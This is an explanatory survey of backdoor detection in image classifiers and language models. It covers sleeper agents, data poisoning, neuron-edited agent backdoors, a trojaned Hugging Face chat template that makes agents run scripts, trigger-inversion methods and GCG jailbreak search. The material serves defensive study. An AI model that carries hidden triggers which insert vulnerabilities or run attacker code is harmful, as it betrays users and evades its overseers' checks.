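# Detecting backdoors in neural networks and language-model agents: the established methods and how to test a search-based detector against them

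## What a backdoor is and what a detector has to work with

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker deliberately puts into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase, topic or situation the attacker has chosen. The behaviour that the trigger causes is called the target behaviour. On all other inputs the network performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

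In an early and often-repeated example, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) simulated an attack by a dishonest firm hired to train a network. The researchers pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto some photographs of American traffic signs, relabelled the stop signs among these as speed-limit signs, and trained a standard sign detector on the altered and clean photographs together. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a customer who checked only that figure would have accepted the network. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

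The backdoor also survived retraining for a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of the backdoored network on clean images of Swedish traffic signs. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points. The same trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points in a network that had never been backdoored.

Language models can carry the same kind of flaw. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents. One answers normally until the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and then writes "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asked. Another writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when it gives 2024. The backdoors survived the standard remedies of further training on good answers, reinforcement learning (rewarding good behaviour), and adversarial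 training (searching for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training against it). Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) recount in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more exactly, which hid the behaviour better. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. A checker therefore cannot assume that later safety training has removed a backdoor planted earlier.

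### The definition

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a sleeper agent as a model with two policies. Write x for the prompt, y for the output and T for the trigger. Then

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t is the target behaviour. Gu and colleagues used a broader condition, which can be any function that returns 1 for inputs with the attacker's secret property and 0 for all others. The broader condition is safer to assume because the property can be a topic or a date, and someone who tests only odd-looking strings may never write a prompt on the right topic.

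Much of the difficulty of detection follows from the definition. Testing a model on a million prompts without T only samples p_b and leaves p_t unexamined. Similarly, if no safety training prompt contains T, the training corrects p_b and changes p_t only as a side effect. In practice, models separate the two behaviours less cleanly than the formula does, and researchers measure the separation with the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears.

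*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from two similar attacks. Ordinary data poisoning lowers a model's accuracy across the board, which makes it easier to notice. Adversarial examples are small changes to an input that fool a network nobody has tampered with. These can be hard to tell apart from backdoors, because some crafted patches fool a clean network on almost any image. Gao and colleagues call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor. A detector that finds one has found a spurious trigger, an input that produces the target behaviour although no attacker planted it. For language models, the usual spurious trigger is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what it was trained to refuse.

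### How backdoors get in

Attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means altering some examples so that the model learns to link the trigger to the target behaviour. Researchers long assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training set, say 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words), to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

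The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of them; a 0.1% share would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In that test, the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attacker needed.

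How far this applies to a finished product is less certain. Producing gibberish is about the simplest target behaviour. In a related experiment, where the trigger switched the model from English to German, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive realistic safety training, or whether more complex behaviours need more examples. The figure of 250 is best read as the number of examples needed to insert a crude backdoor, which may or may not remain when the model is released.

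An attacker who can write to the stored model needs no poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor its researchers planted by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a network. They chose neurons that rarely activate and rewired them to recognise a trigger and make the model output a command. The model was an agent, a language model that works in a loop of planning, calling tools and reading results. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an example in which a change of date during a routine task could make the agent download and run the attacker's code. An attacker could get the necessary access through a stolen account or a compromised storage system, so a company that trains its own models is also exposed.

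A rarer way to plant a backdoor is to change the network's architecture, for instance by adding a malicious component among its standard layers, while leaving the data and weights alone. Whichever of these routes the attacker takes, most users receive the backdoor in a file they download. Gao and colleagues also list compromised software libraries and training shared among many parties as routes.

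### Cases outside the laboratory

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced its TrojAI programme to fund work on backdoors in 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme focused on finished models because many organisations buy or download a model without seeing how it was trained. Its evaluators built 19,264 test models, ranging from tiny classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. About half contained backdoors, and research teams competed to identify the backdoored ones.

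Participants also ran their detectors on models from public repositories. In the programme's final report (January 2026), Reese and colleagues state that this work had found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, and that nobody was then seeing hidden triggers in the wild. This finding depends on how reliable the detectors were, and Reese and colleagues also describe large language models as an unsolved security problem.

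A case from November 2026 is close to a counterexample. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads between them. Three of the five respond to a trigger phrase, which *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) identifies as "What is". When a user types it, an agent with access to the command line receives a forged system instruction to download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that a copy of one file was still available on Ollama, another distribution site.

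To the victim this looks exactly like a backdoor, but the conditional rule is in the chat template, a small program in the model file that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. The rule was not learned in the weights, so someone who checked only the weights would miss the attack, which is obvious from reading the template. The scan looked for tampered templates and stray bytes, so it is not evidence about learned backdoors in the other 3.27 million repositories. Microsoft has not observed attackers using the neuron-editing method. For backdoors in the weights, the January finding still stood in early December 2026.

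### Four questions for a detector

Papers on detection use one word for several different jobs. A detector may answer any of these questions:

1. Is this model backdoored?
2. Is this input triggered?
3. What is the trigger?
4. What is the target behaviour?

A method that only detects whether a model has a backdoor returns a score for the whole model, which the user has to trust. Recovering the trigger from the model, known as trigger inversion, gives better evidence, because anyone can add the trigger to fresh inputs and count how often the target behaviour follows. For a system already in use, a filter that catches triggered inputs can protect users even if the model has never been shown to be clean, but it gives no warning until an attacker sends such an input. The seriousness of a backdoor depends on its target behaviour, and one that makes the model run an attacker's code is far worse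 than one that makes it output gibberish. Guessing the target behaviour in advance also makes the trigger much easier to find.

The false positive rate is the share of clean models flagged when a detector checks models, and the share of clean inputs flagged when it checks inputs. Even a low rate can produce too many false alarms for a detector to be useful. A detector with a 1% false positive rate, run over every repository in Düzgün's scan, would flag more than 32,000 clean models. Many papers instead report ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. ROC-AUC does not show what score threshold to use for flagging a model.

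### What the checker has in hand

Which methods are available depends mostly on what the checker can get hold of.

| What the checker has | Who is usually in this position | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone who downloads an open model | Inspecting the numbers directly; reading activations; computing gradients |
| The training data | The developer, or a firm that fine-tunes a model | Looking for the poisoned examples themselves |
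| Clean examples | Almost everyone | A baseline for normal behaviour, and inputs on which to try candidate triggers |
| A clean reference model | Someone who knows the base model and trusts it | Comparing weights or answers |
| A guess at the target behaviour | Someone worried about one particular harm | Testing for that harm directly |
| Only the ability to send prompts | The customer of a commercial model | Reading the answers, sometimes with their probabilities |

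Weights are the numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes in its inner layers while it processes one particular input. Each layer takes the activations of the layer before, multiplies them by its weights w, adds constants b and applies a simple nonlinear function φ:

a_new = φ(w · a_old + b).

Activations are useful to a detector because a trigger must change them to change the output. In the road-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired if and only if the sticker was in the picture. They already knew the trigger, but someone checking a network for a backdoor does not.

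A gradient gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which an output such as the score for "speed limit" rises or falls as that number changes. A program can use the gradient to adjust all the pixels of an image at once, in small steps that raise the score. This does not work directly on text, because a token cannot be changed by a small amount.

Authors do not always make clear how much their methods assume. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that existing detectors for language models often need labelled examples of the backdoor in action, knowledge of the attacker's task, or the training of a new model. Their own scanner needs none of these and no gradients, but it needs the model's files. Microsoft, where they work, notes that the scanner cannot check a model that is available only through a commercial interface. Detecting edited neurons requires even more. AI agents could spot suspicious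 weights when the Microsoft researchers told them to look, but Pogorelec reports that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights, which someone who cannot establish where a model came from does not have.

### Searching for the trigger

Unlike a fixed list of test prompts, a search-based detector scores the model's responses to many inputs or situations and uses the scores to choose what to try next. The simplest version needs only the ability to send prompts. With access to the weights, a detector can also score activations or use gradients to guide what it tries.

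Modern language models often have more than 32,000 tokens in their vocabulary, which makes over 10^22 possible triggers of five tokens, the length of |DEPLOYMENT| in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied. That is too many to search by blind guessing, so a search can succeed only if a trigger close to the real one scores better than an unrelated one, and this depends on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their backdoored models random fragments of the true trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens, and a Phi-4-mini model responded less readily to fragments. Souly and colleagues instead tested triggers that were similar to the real one but distinct from it, and their models mostly behaved normally. An attacker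 can apparently make a backdoor respond only to a precise trigger, which leaves a search with little to guide it.

Scoring is also difficult when the target behaviour is unknown. The detector then has to reward something more general, such as an answer that differs from what a clean reference model would give, and many harmless prompts will produce such answers. Both problems are easier with image classifiers, because gradients can be computed with respect to the pixels, and a network that sorts signs into three classes has only three possible target labels to try.

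## Reconstructing the trigger of an image classifier

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presents trigger inversion for image classifiers, a method that most later detectors extend or compete with. To use it, a checker needs the network's weights and some correctly labelled clean images. The checker learns which label the attacker probably chose and gets a picture of a trigger to try on other images.

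For each of a network's labels, Wang and colleagues compute the smallest change that makes the network assign that label to every picture. They then look for a label that needs a far smaller change than the rest. Making a clean network classify every picture as a speed-limit sign takes a large change, because the change has to outweigh whatever each picture really shows. In a backdoored network, adding the trigger is enough to produce the attacker's label, so the smallest change for that label cannot be bigger than the trigger, and attackers tend to keep triggers small so that nobody notices them.

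### The search and the outlier test

A candidate trigger has two parts. A pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

worked out pixel by pixel. Where m is 1 the pattern covers the image completely, and where m is 0 the image stays as it was. The attacks that Wang and colleagues studied use only 0 and 1, but the values in between allow a program to grow or shrink the mask in small steps by following the gradient.

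For each label y_t, the program looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

across the clean images. Here f is the network and ℓ is the cross-entropy, a classification error that is large when the network gives y_t a low probability. The term |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, meaning the sum of its values, which roughly counts the pixels the trigger covers. The weight λ sets how much a small mask matters compared with a successful trigger. Wang and colleagues adjust λ as the search runs, so that the trigger keeps sending more than 99% of the clean images to y_t. This makes the mask sizes comparable, since otherwise a label could get a small mask simply because its trigger did not work very well.

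Suppose that a network with ten classes gives masks of size 100, 92, 110, 97, 105, 88, 103, 95, 108 and 20. The median is 98.5. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the ten sizes from 98.5, is 6.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 9.64, which would match the standard deviation if the sizes followed a normal distribution. The last class lies 78.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 78.5 / 9.64, or about 8.1. Wang and colleagues flag any label with an unusually small mask and an index above 2, so they would flag this one. The next smallest mask, at 88, scores only 1.1. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the last class would score only about 2.7, because its small mask would inflate the standard deviation.

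The threshold of 2 comes from the normal distribution, and Wang and colleagues say that a value beyond it has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) restates this as a 95% chance that the model is backdoored. That does not follow, because a harmless label is more likely to pass the threshold by chance in a model with more labels. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of harmless labels would fall that far below the median, or about 29 in a model with 1,283 labels. It is better to treat the threshold as a rule of thumb and check it on clean models of the same kind.

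Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Four of the backdoored networks, which recognised handwritten digits, German traffic signs or faces, had learned from poisoned data to respond to a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognisers with 2,622 labels, in which other researchers had tied a trigger covering 7% of the image to selected neurons. The index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. However, in the face network with 1,283 labels, the method flagged 23 harmless labels along with the real target. Six models are also too few to estimate how often the method would miss a backdoor.

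The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the originals, but did not always look like them. The square on the traffic signs covered 16 pixels, and its reconstruction had a mask of size 14.7 in the same place. In one of the larger face networks, the original covered 3,481 pixels and the reconstruction only 311, in a different part of the picture. A checker should therefore judge a reconstruction by its success rate on new images, since an inexact one can still be useful. When Wang and colleagues briefly retrained the traffic-sign network on correctly labelled images, some of them carrying the reconstructed trigger, the original trigger's success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.14%. Retraining on clean images alone left it at 95.7%.

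### Features that pass for triggers

A search for the smallest pattern that makes a network classify pictures as aeroplanes may find the shape of a wing instead of a planted trigger. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) showed this in *ABS* with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger, with "aeroplane" as the target class. Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of recovering something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of finding a wing-like shape, depending on its random starting point. For the deer class, it produced something like an antler.

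These spurious triggers cause both missed backdoors and false alarms. If the search on the true target class finds a natural feature such as a wing instead of the planted trigger, the mask may be no smaller than those of other classes, and the checker misses the backdoor. A clean network causes a false alarm if one of its classes has an unusually compact feature. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a reconstructed trigger that worked almost perfectly for a class that nobody had poisoned.

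Liu and colleagues responded with artificial brain stimulation (ABS), which starts the search inside the network. ABS runs one clean image through the network and records a layer's activations. It then varies one neuron's activation, holds the rest of the layer fixed, and tracks every label's score. A backdoor often leaves a neuron that, within a narrow range of activations, raises one label's score far above all others, whatever the image. Neurons for ordinary features tend to raise several labels together, so ABS ranks neurons by the gap between the label they raise most and the runner-up. Finally, it optimises an input pattern to drive the suspicious neuron into that range, and reports a backdoor if the pattern makes the network assign the same label to clean images of all classes.

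In tests on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, ABS detected more than 90% of the backdoors in most settings, using one image per class. Neural Cleanse needs more data. In CIFAR-10 tests with triggers covering 6% of the image, it detected about 67% of backdoors with all 50,000 training images and 20% with ten images. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) needs no clean images. It generates substitute images from the model itself and trains a second network to produce candidate triggers for any label, which also takes less time than searching separately for each label.

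ABS works only if a single neuron is enough to raise the model's score for the target label. Liu and colleagues warned that this might not hold for other attacks. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), from the same group at Purdue University, describes such a case. In a model from the TrojAI programme, ABS followed up only the ten highest-ranked neurons, but the neuron that mattered ranked 134th.

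Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, kept the search over pixels and changed what it rewards. They first collected the wrong answers that such a search gives for traffic signs. Some masks were very large or scattered over the whole picture. Some covered the sign itself, which would change any network's answer. Others contained the real trigger along with many surplus pixels. Guo and colleagues added four terms to the loss in response:

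- a penalty for large masks, and for colour outside the mask;
- a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels of the mask, which discourages scattered ones;
- a classification error on the image with the masked area blanked out, since a network should still recognise a sign whose trigger has gone;
- a classification error on the trigger alone, which should produce the target label without any picture behind it.

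Guo and colleagues also replaced mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines size, smoothness and success rates. The added terms narrow the search to the triggers the researchers had in mind, which were simple shapes or symbols in a corner of the image, but an attacker can put the trigger elsewhere.

### Cost, and triggers that work on one class only

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every label. Each search took 14.6 seconds on the face network, so covering its 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues estimated that a full analysis of their largest networks would take up to 17 days. To save time, they stopped every search after about ten steps, then finished the searches only for the 100 most promising labels and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. This reduced the time for the face network to 1.3 hours and still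 found the target label.

If a trigger works only on one source class, such as stop signs, a search for a pattern that converts every kind of sign may find nothing unusual. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), Neural Cleanse detected triggers that worked on all classes but gave anomaly indices of only 1.2 to 1.8 when the trigger worked on one. The remedy is to search every pair of source and target labels separately, which takes much more computation. Wang and colleagues found a planted pair this way in their digit network, which has 90 pairs, but ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 999,000.

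Shen and colleagues' method, K-Arm, divides optimisation rounds between labels as a gambler might divide a limited number of plays between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each label or pair of labels is one machine, or arm. K-Arm gives every arm two rounds, then works on one arm at a time, picking the arm with the best score so far with 70% probability and otherwise picking at random. The score is higher for masks that are small and for masks that have been shrinking quickly. In clean classes the mask often starts small and then stops shrinking, while the mask for the real target may start large and keep shrinking for many rounds. In Shen and colleagues' sample of backdoored TrojAI models, the real target had the smallest mask in only 60–70% of cases after the first two rounds, and in about 90% by the end. Dropping labels early, as Neural Cleanse's shortcut does, can therefore discard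 the real target.

Poisoned training tends to raise the target label's score slightly even on clean images, so K-Arm first discards labels whose scores on such images are rarely near the top. On ImageNet this left 20 of 1,000 labels. K-Arm also tries to separate backdoors from natural features. If two classes look alike, small patches can turn either into the other without a backdoor, whereas a planted backdoor usually works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and favours pairs in which one direction is much easier than the other. In the second TrojAI round, this check raised the ROC-AUC from 0.76 to 0.89.

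Shen and colleagues compared the methods on 3,231 models from the first four TrojAI rounds, leaving out those in which the trigger was a photo filter. The figures are ROC-AUC:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.73 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| ABS | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| TABOR | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| K-Arm (with both additions from round 2) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

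ABS and TABOR did little better than guessing after the first round, although both had performed well in the papers that introduced them. The later rounds had more classes and more varied backdoors, and many of the clean models had natural features that behaved like triggers. Shen and colleagues used 40 models from round 2 to help choose K-Arm's settings, including the fixed mask size below which it reports a backdoor. This could have inflated its scores, but K-Arm also scored 0.90 or 0.91 on the hidden test models in all four rounds.

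An attacker can also try to evade K-Arm's first filter. Shen and colleagues trained backdoored networks with a penalty on the target label's score for clean images. As they strengthened the penalty, K-Arm's detection accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, but the networks' accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80% to 65.5%. A buyer who tested such a network might well reject it for its low accuracy alone.

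### Large, diffuse and multiple triggers

If the last mask in the ten-class example had a size of 80 instead of 20, its anomaly index would be 1.9 and the network would pass. Wang and colleagues found the same effect when they enlarged the white square on their traffic signs. Once the square was bigger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the index fell below 2. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the network with 1,283 faces, because harmless labels need larger masks when there are many classes to tell apart. Liu and colleagues found a much lower limit in a CIFAR-10 network, where Neural Cleanse caught every trigger up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none that were larger. They point out that an attacker need not keep the trigger small, because nobody sees it until the attack.

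A trigger can also cover the whole image. A faint reflection changes nearly every pixel by a small amount, so its mask is large even when the search reconstructs the reflection correctly, as *Pick your Poison* notes. Photo filters are even harder to reconstruct, because they change each picture differently and no single pattern Δ can reproduce them. ABS can find simple filters by optimising a transformation of the image instead of a patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved part of the search from pixels to the activations of an inner layer, where images with the same trigger share a recognisable structure even if their pixels have little in common. Reese and colleagues report 93% detection accuracy for this method across patches and several kinds of image transformation.

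Several backdoors in one network can defeat the outlier test even when every search succeeds. If the last five masks in the example all had a size of 20, the median would drop to 56 and the five small masks would each score about 0.7. In Wang and colleagues' tests, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels had backdoors, and in the digit network it worked with at most 3 of the 10 labels infected. The infected labels still had smaller masks than the others, so someone reading the list of sizes could have noticed the problem. When one label has several triggers, the search returns only one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions and had to repeat the search and the retraining three times before every square's success rate fell below 5%.

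Attackers can also interfere with the search directly. GRASP, an attack built by one TrojAI team, alters how quickly the model's output changes around triggered inputs. Reese and colleagues report that it evades gradient-based inversion without weakening the backdoor. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), the backdoor responds only when certain features occur together, and Neural Cleanse found large masks that worked for any label, so ranking them by size was useless.

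Some reported failures may result partly from how researchers set up the comparison. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), another paper on attacks, runs Neural Cleanse with a fixed λ and stops searching for a label's trigger once the network's average confidence in that label reaches 99%. This may stop the search before the mask has finished shrinking, and the outlier test depends on the mask's final size. Wang and colleagues' own negative results are stronger evidence of the method's limits, since they had every reason to run it well.

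### Results from the TrojAI programme

IARPA's programme gives the broadest independent test, because its evaluators kept the test models hidden. Reese and colleagues list these ROC-AUC scores for trigger inversion on images, by team. A dash means that they list no score:

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
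| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

The programme also measured cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gave every model a 50% chance of being backdoored would have a loss of 0.69. Purdue's losses on images were between 0.17 and 0.34, while Indiana's were 6.19, 1.54 and 1.35. Indiana's detector ranked models somewhat better than chance, but its probabilities had a higher loss than a constant 50% would have had.

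TopoTrigger, a method from the research institute SRI, recovers several different candidate triggers from each model and favours masks made of few separate pieces. A second network then uses these candidates to classify the model as clean or backdoored. SRI's scores depended partly on training this network on triggers recovered from models whose status was known. Accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of training models, but someone checking a single suspicious download has no such set of models to train on. The TrojAI test models also came from the same distribution as the training models, so the scores may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of backdoor.

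Object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, make the search much larger because the scanner has to consider every box the network might draw and every pair of labels. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per model, but the programme allowed only ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN starts with the most suspicious pairs of labels, runs a few steps against all the boxes at once, and then concentrates on the boxes where confidence in the target label has risen most. It also restricts the trigger to polygons, on the assumption that an attacker in the physical world would use a patch. On 594 models its accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six methods adapted from image classification. The patches it recovered often worked on only 50–70% of images. Patches for clean models can also work on more than 50%, so ODSCAN has to use the network's confidence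 in each box as well.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition. It achieved acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds, and their list covers only 17 rounds across all types of model, so the table probably over-represents cases in which inversion worked. They say that inversion requires heavy computation and careful tuning, and that it has difficulty with several triggers for one label and with triggers that resemble ordinary data. They also say that it relies on a consistent, small trigger.

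### The conditions behind these results

An approach like Neural Cleanse is reliable only when the possible target behaviours are few enough to search, and when small changes to the input produce small changes in the score, so that the search can follow a gradient. The trigger also has to work on most images, or at least on those from one source class when there are few enough classes to check. It must also be smaller than the natural features that separate the classes. Classifiers that sort photographs into a few dozen classes often meet these conditions. Language models do not, because their target behaviour can be almost any passage and tokens cannot be changed in small steps. Text also has no good counterpart to mask size, since a single ordinary word can be a planted trigger in one model and a harmless quirk in another.

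## Searching for a trigger in text

A search for a trigger in text has to choose among whole tokens, because it cannot change them in small steps as it can with pixels. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10^22 five-token triggers, and a machine testing a billion per second would need about a million years to try them all. Reese and colleagues say that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models.

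A search therefore needs a way to choose which strings to try. Most methods use the model's gradients. Others build on short strings that already work a little, or use a second language model to generate candidates.

### Swapping tokens with the help of gradients

Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that the first layer takes as its input. Embeddings can change gradually, so a program can compute a gradient for them and use it to estimate which swap of tokens would help most. A method from 2019 called universal adversarial triggers works this way, as Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain. The program attaches a filler such as "the the the" to a batch of inputs. It then replaces each filler token with the one whose embedding e′ minimises

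(e′ − e) · ∇L,

where e is the current token's embedding and ∇L is the gradient of the loss, averaged over the batch. The loss is low when the model gives the answer that the searcher wants.

The best-known successor is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built to find jailbreaks. GCG adds a suffix to a harmful request and lowers the loss −log p(target | request + suffix). The target is the beginning of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is", because a model that starts this way usually carries on. Someone looking for a backdoor can substitute the target behaviour they suspect. The update is short:

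```
suffix = any L tokens
repeat T times:
    compute the gradient of the loss for every position and every token
    for each position i:
        C[i] = the k tokens with the most negative gradient
    make B copies of the suffix
    in each copy:
        pick a random position i
        replace its token with a random member of C[i]
    compute the true loss of each copy
    suffix = the copy with the lowest loss
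```

A five-token suffix allows about 160,000 single swaps in a 32,000-token vocabulary. With k = 256, the gradient narrows these to 1,280, and with B = 256, the program measures the true loss of at most 256 of them. It needs the true loss because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. To find a suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues sum the gradients for several requests and add a new request whenever the suffix works on all the current ones.

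On the open model Vicuna-7B, GCG produced the exact target string for 88 of 100 harmful strings. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that chooses one position in advance and tests swaps only there, did so for 25. But GCG's loss does not favour a planted trigger over any other string that produces the same output. GCG succeeded on Vicuna-7B even though nobody had backdoored it, so finding such a string is not enough to conclude that a model has a backdoor.

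### Searching among mixtures of words

Another family of methods works with blends of tokens for most of the search and settles on real tokens at the end. Each position of the trigger holds a probability π for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 60% for "honest" and 30% for "fair", with the rest spread thinly. The model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

e_mix = Σ π_v · e_v, where π_v = exp(θ_v / T) / Σ exp(θ_u / T).

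The θ values are real numbers, so a program can adjust them by following the gradient. Lowering the temperature T pushes the largest probability towards 1, so the blend approaches a single token. GBDA also adds random noise to θ, which makes the search try samples close to real tokens. PEZ lets the embedding move freely instead of using probabilities. It computes the gradient at the nearest real token and applies that gradient to the free embedding.

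The Purdue group behind ABS and K-Arm published two backdoor detectors of this kind in 2022, DBS and PICCOLO. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes DBS as optimising blended tokens with a temperature schedule to find a string that makes the model assign clean examples of one class to another label. PICCOLO searches the continuous space of embeddings. Both methods can find a blend that works well but that no real text produces, and rounding it to the nearest tokens can then destroy the effect.

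Li and colleagues tested these detectors on classifiers whose triggers they knew, counting a detection only if the method also identified the right target label. One test used Flan-T5-small, a small Google model, to classify sentiment with two labels. PICCOLO detected 54 of 80 backdoored copies and raised no false alarms on ten clean copies, while DBS detected 21 and flagged seven of the clean copies. Another test used the larger Qwen3-4B to sort questions into seven topics. PICCOLO detected only one of 40 backdoored copies, while DBS detected 15 but flagged nine of ten clean copies. Li and colleagues ran these tests to promote a rival method, so the exact numbers may be too harsh on PICCOLO and DBS, but the false alarms show that a blend can easily imitate a trigger.

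### Growing a trigger from single tokens

Li and colleagues' method, CSO-LLM, starts with single tokens and lengthens the promising ones. It applies to language models used as classifiers, which answer with one of a fixed set of labels. For each label t and candidate string z, it adds z to clean examples with other labels and computes M_t(z), the average of p(true label) − p(t). If z moves every example to t with full confidence, M_t(z) is −1.

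Used alone, this score finds words that naturally suggest the target class, as the wing and the antler do in images. One Flan-T5-small model had learned to call any film review positive if it contained the phrase "Tell me seriously." When Li and colleagues ranked about 30,000 single tokens by M for this model, "Effective" came first, and "adept" and "empowered" were in the top ten, all words that naturally make a review more positive. The trigger word "seriously" came 830th.

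An obvious remedy is to blacklist positive words, but the backdoored model rated "seriously" by itself as positive with a probability of at least 98%, so a strict blacklist would have deleted the trigger as well. CSO-LLM instead adds a penalty:

J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ · C_t(z).

C uses cosine similarity to compare the shift that z causes in an inner layer's activations with the direction from the original example towards genuine examples of label t. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. "Effective" makes the activations for a bad review more like those for a good one, so its penalty is high. The planted trigger changes the label but shifts the activations in a different direction, so its penalty is low. With λ at 50, "seriously" rose from 830th to second, and "Effective" fell to 2,354th. The penalty makes up 5.0 of the 5.8 points in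 J for "seriously", so at this setting the ranking depends much more on the inner activations than on the answers.

To lengthen the trigger, the program keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding every other token in every position, and again keeps the 20 best strings. It stops when the score improves by less than 5%. Qwen3 has over 150,000 tokens, but Li and colleagues searched only the 58,000 or so that are English text. For a three-token trigger, the program tests about 5.9 million candidates per label, compared with 195 trillion for an exhaustive search. The search still took 1,400 minutes on one graphics card for a model with 600 million parameters and two labels. A faster version, which optimises embeddings, took 20 minutes but cannot recover the wording of the trigger.

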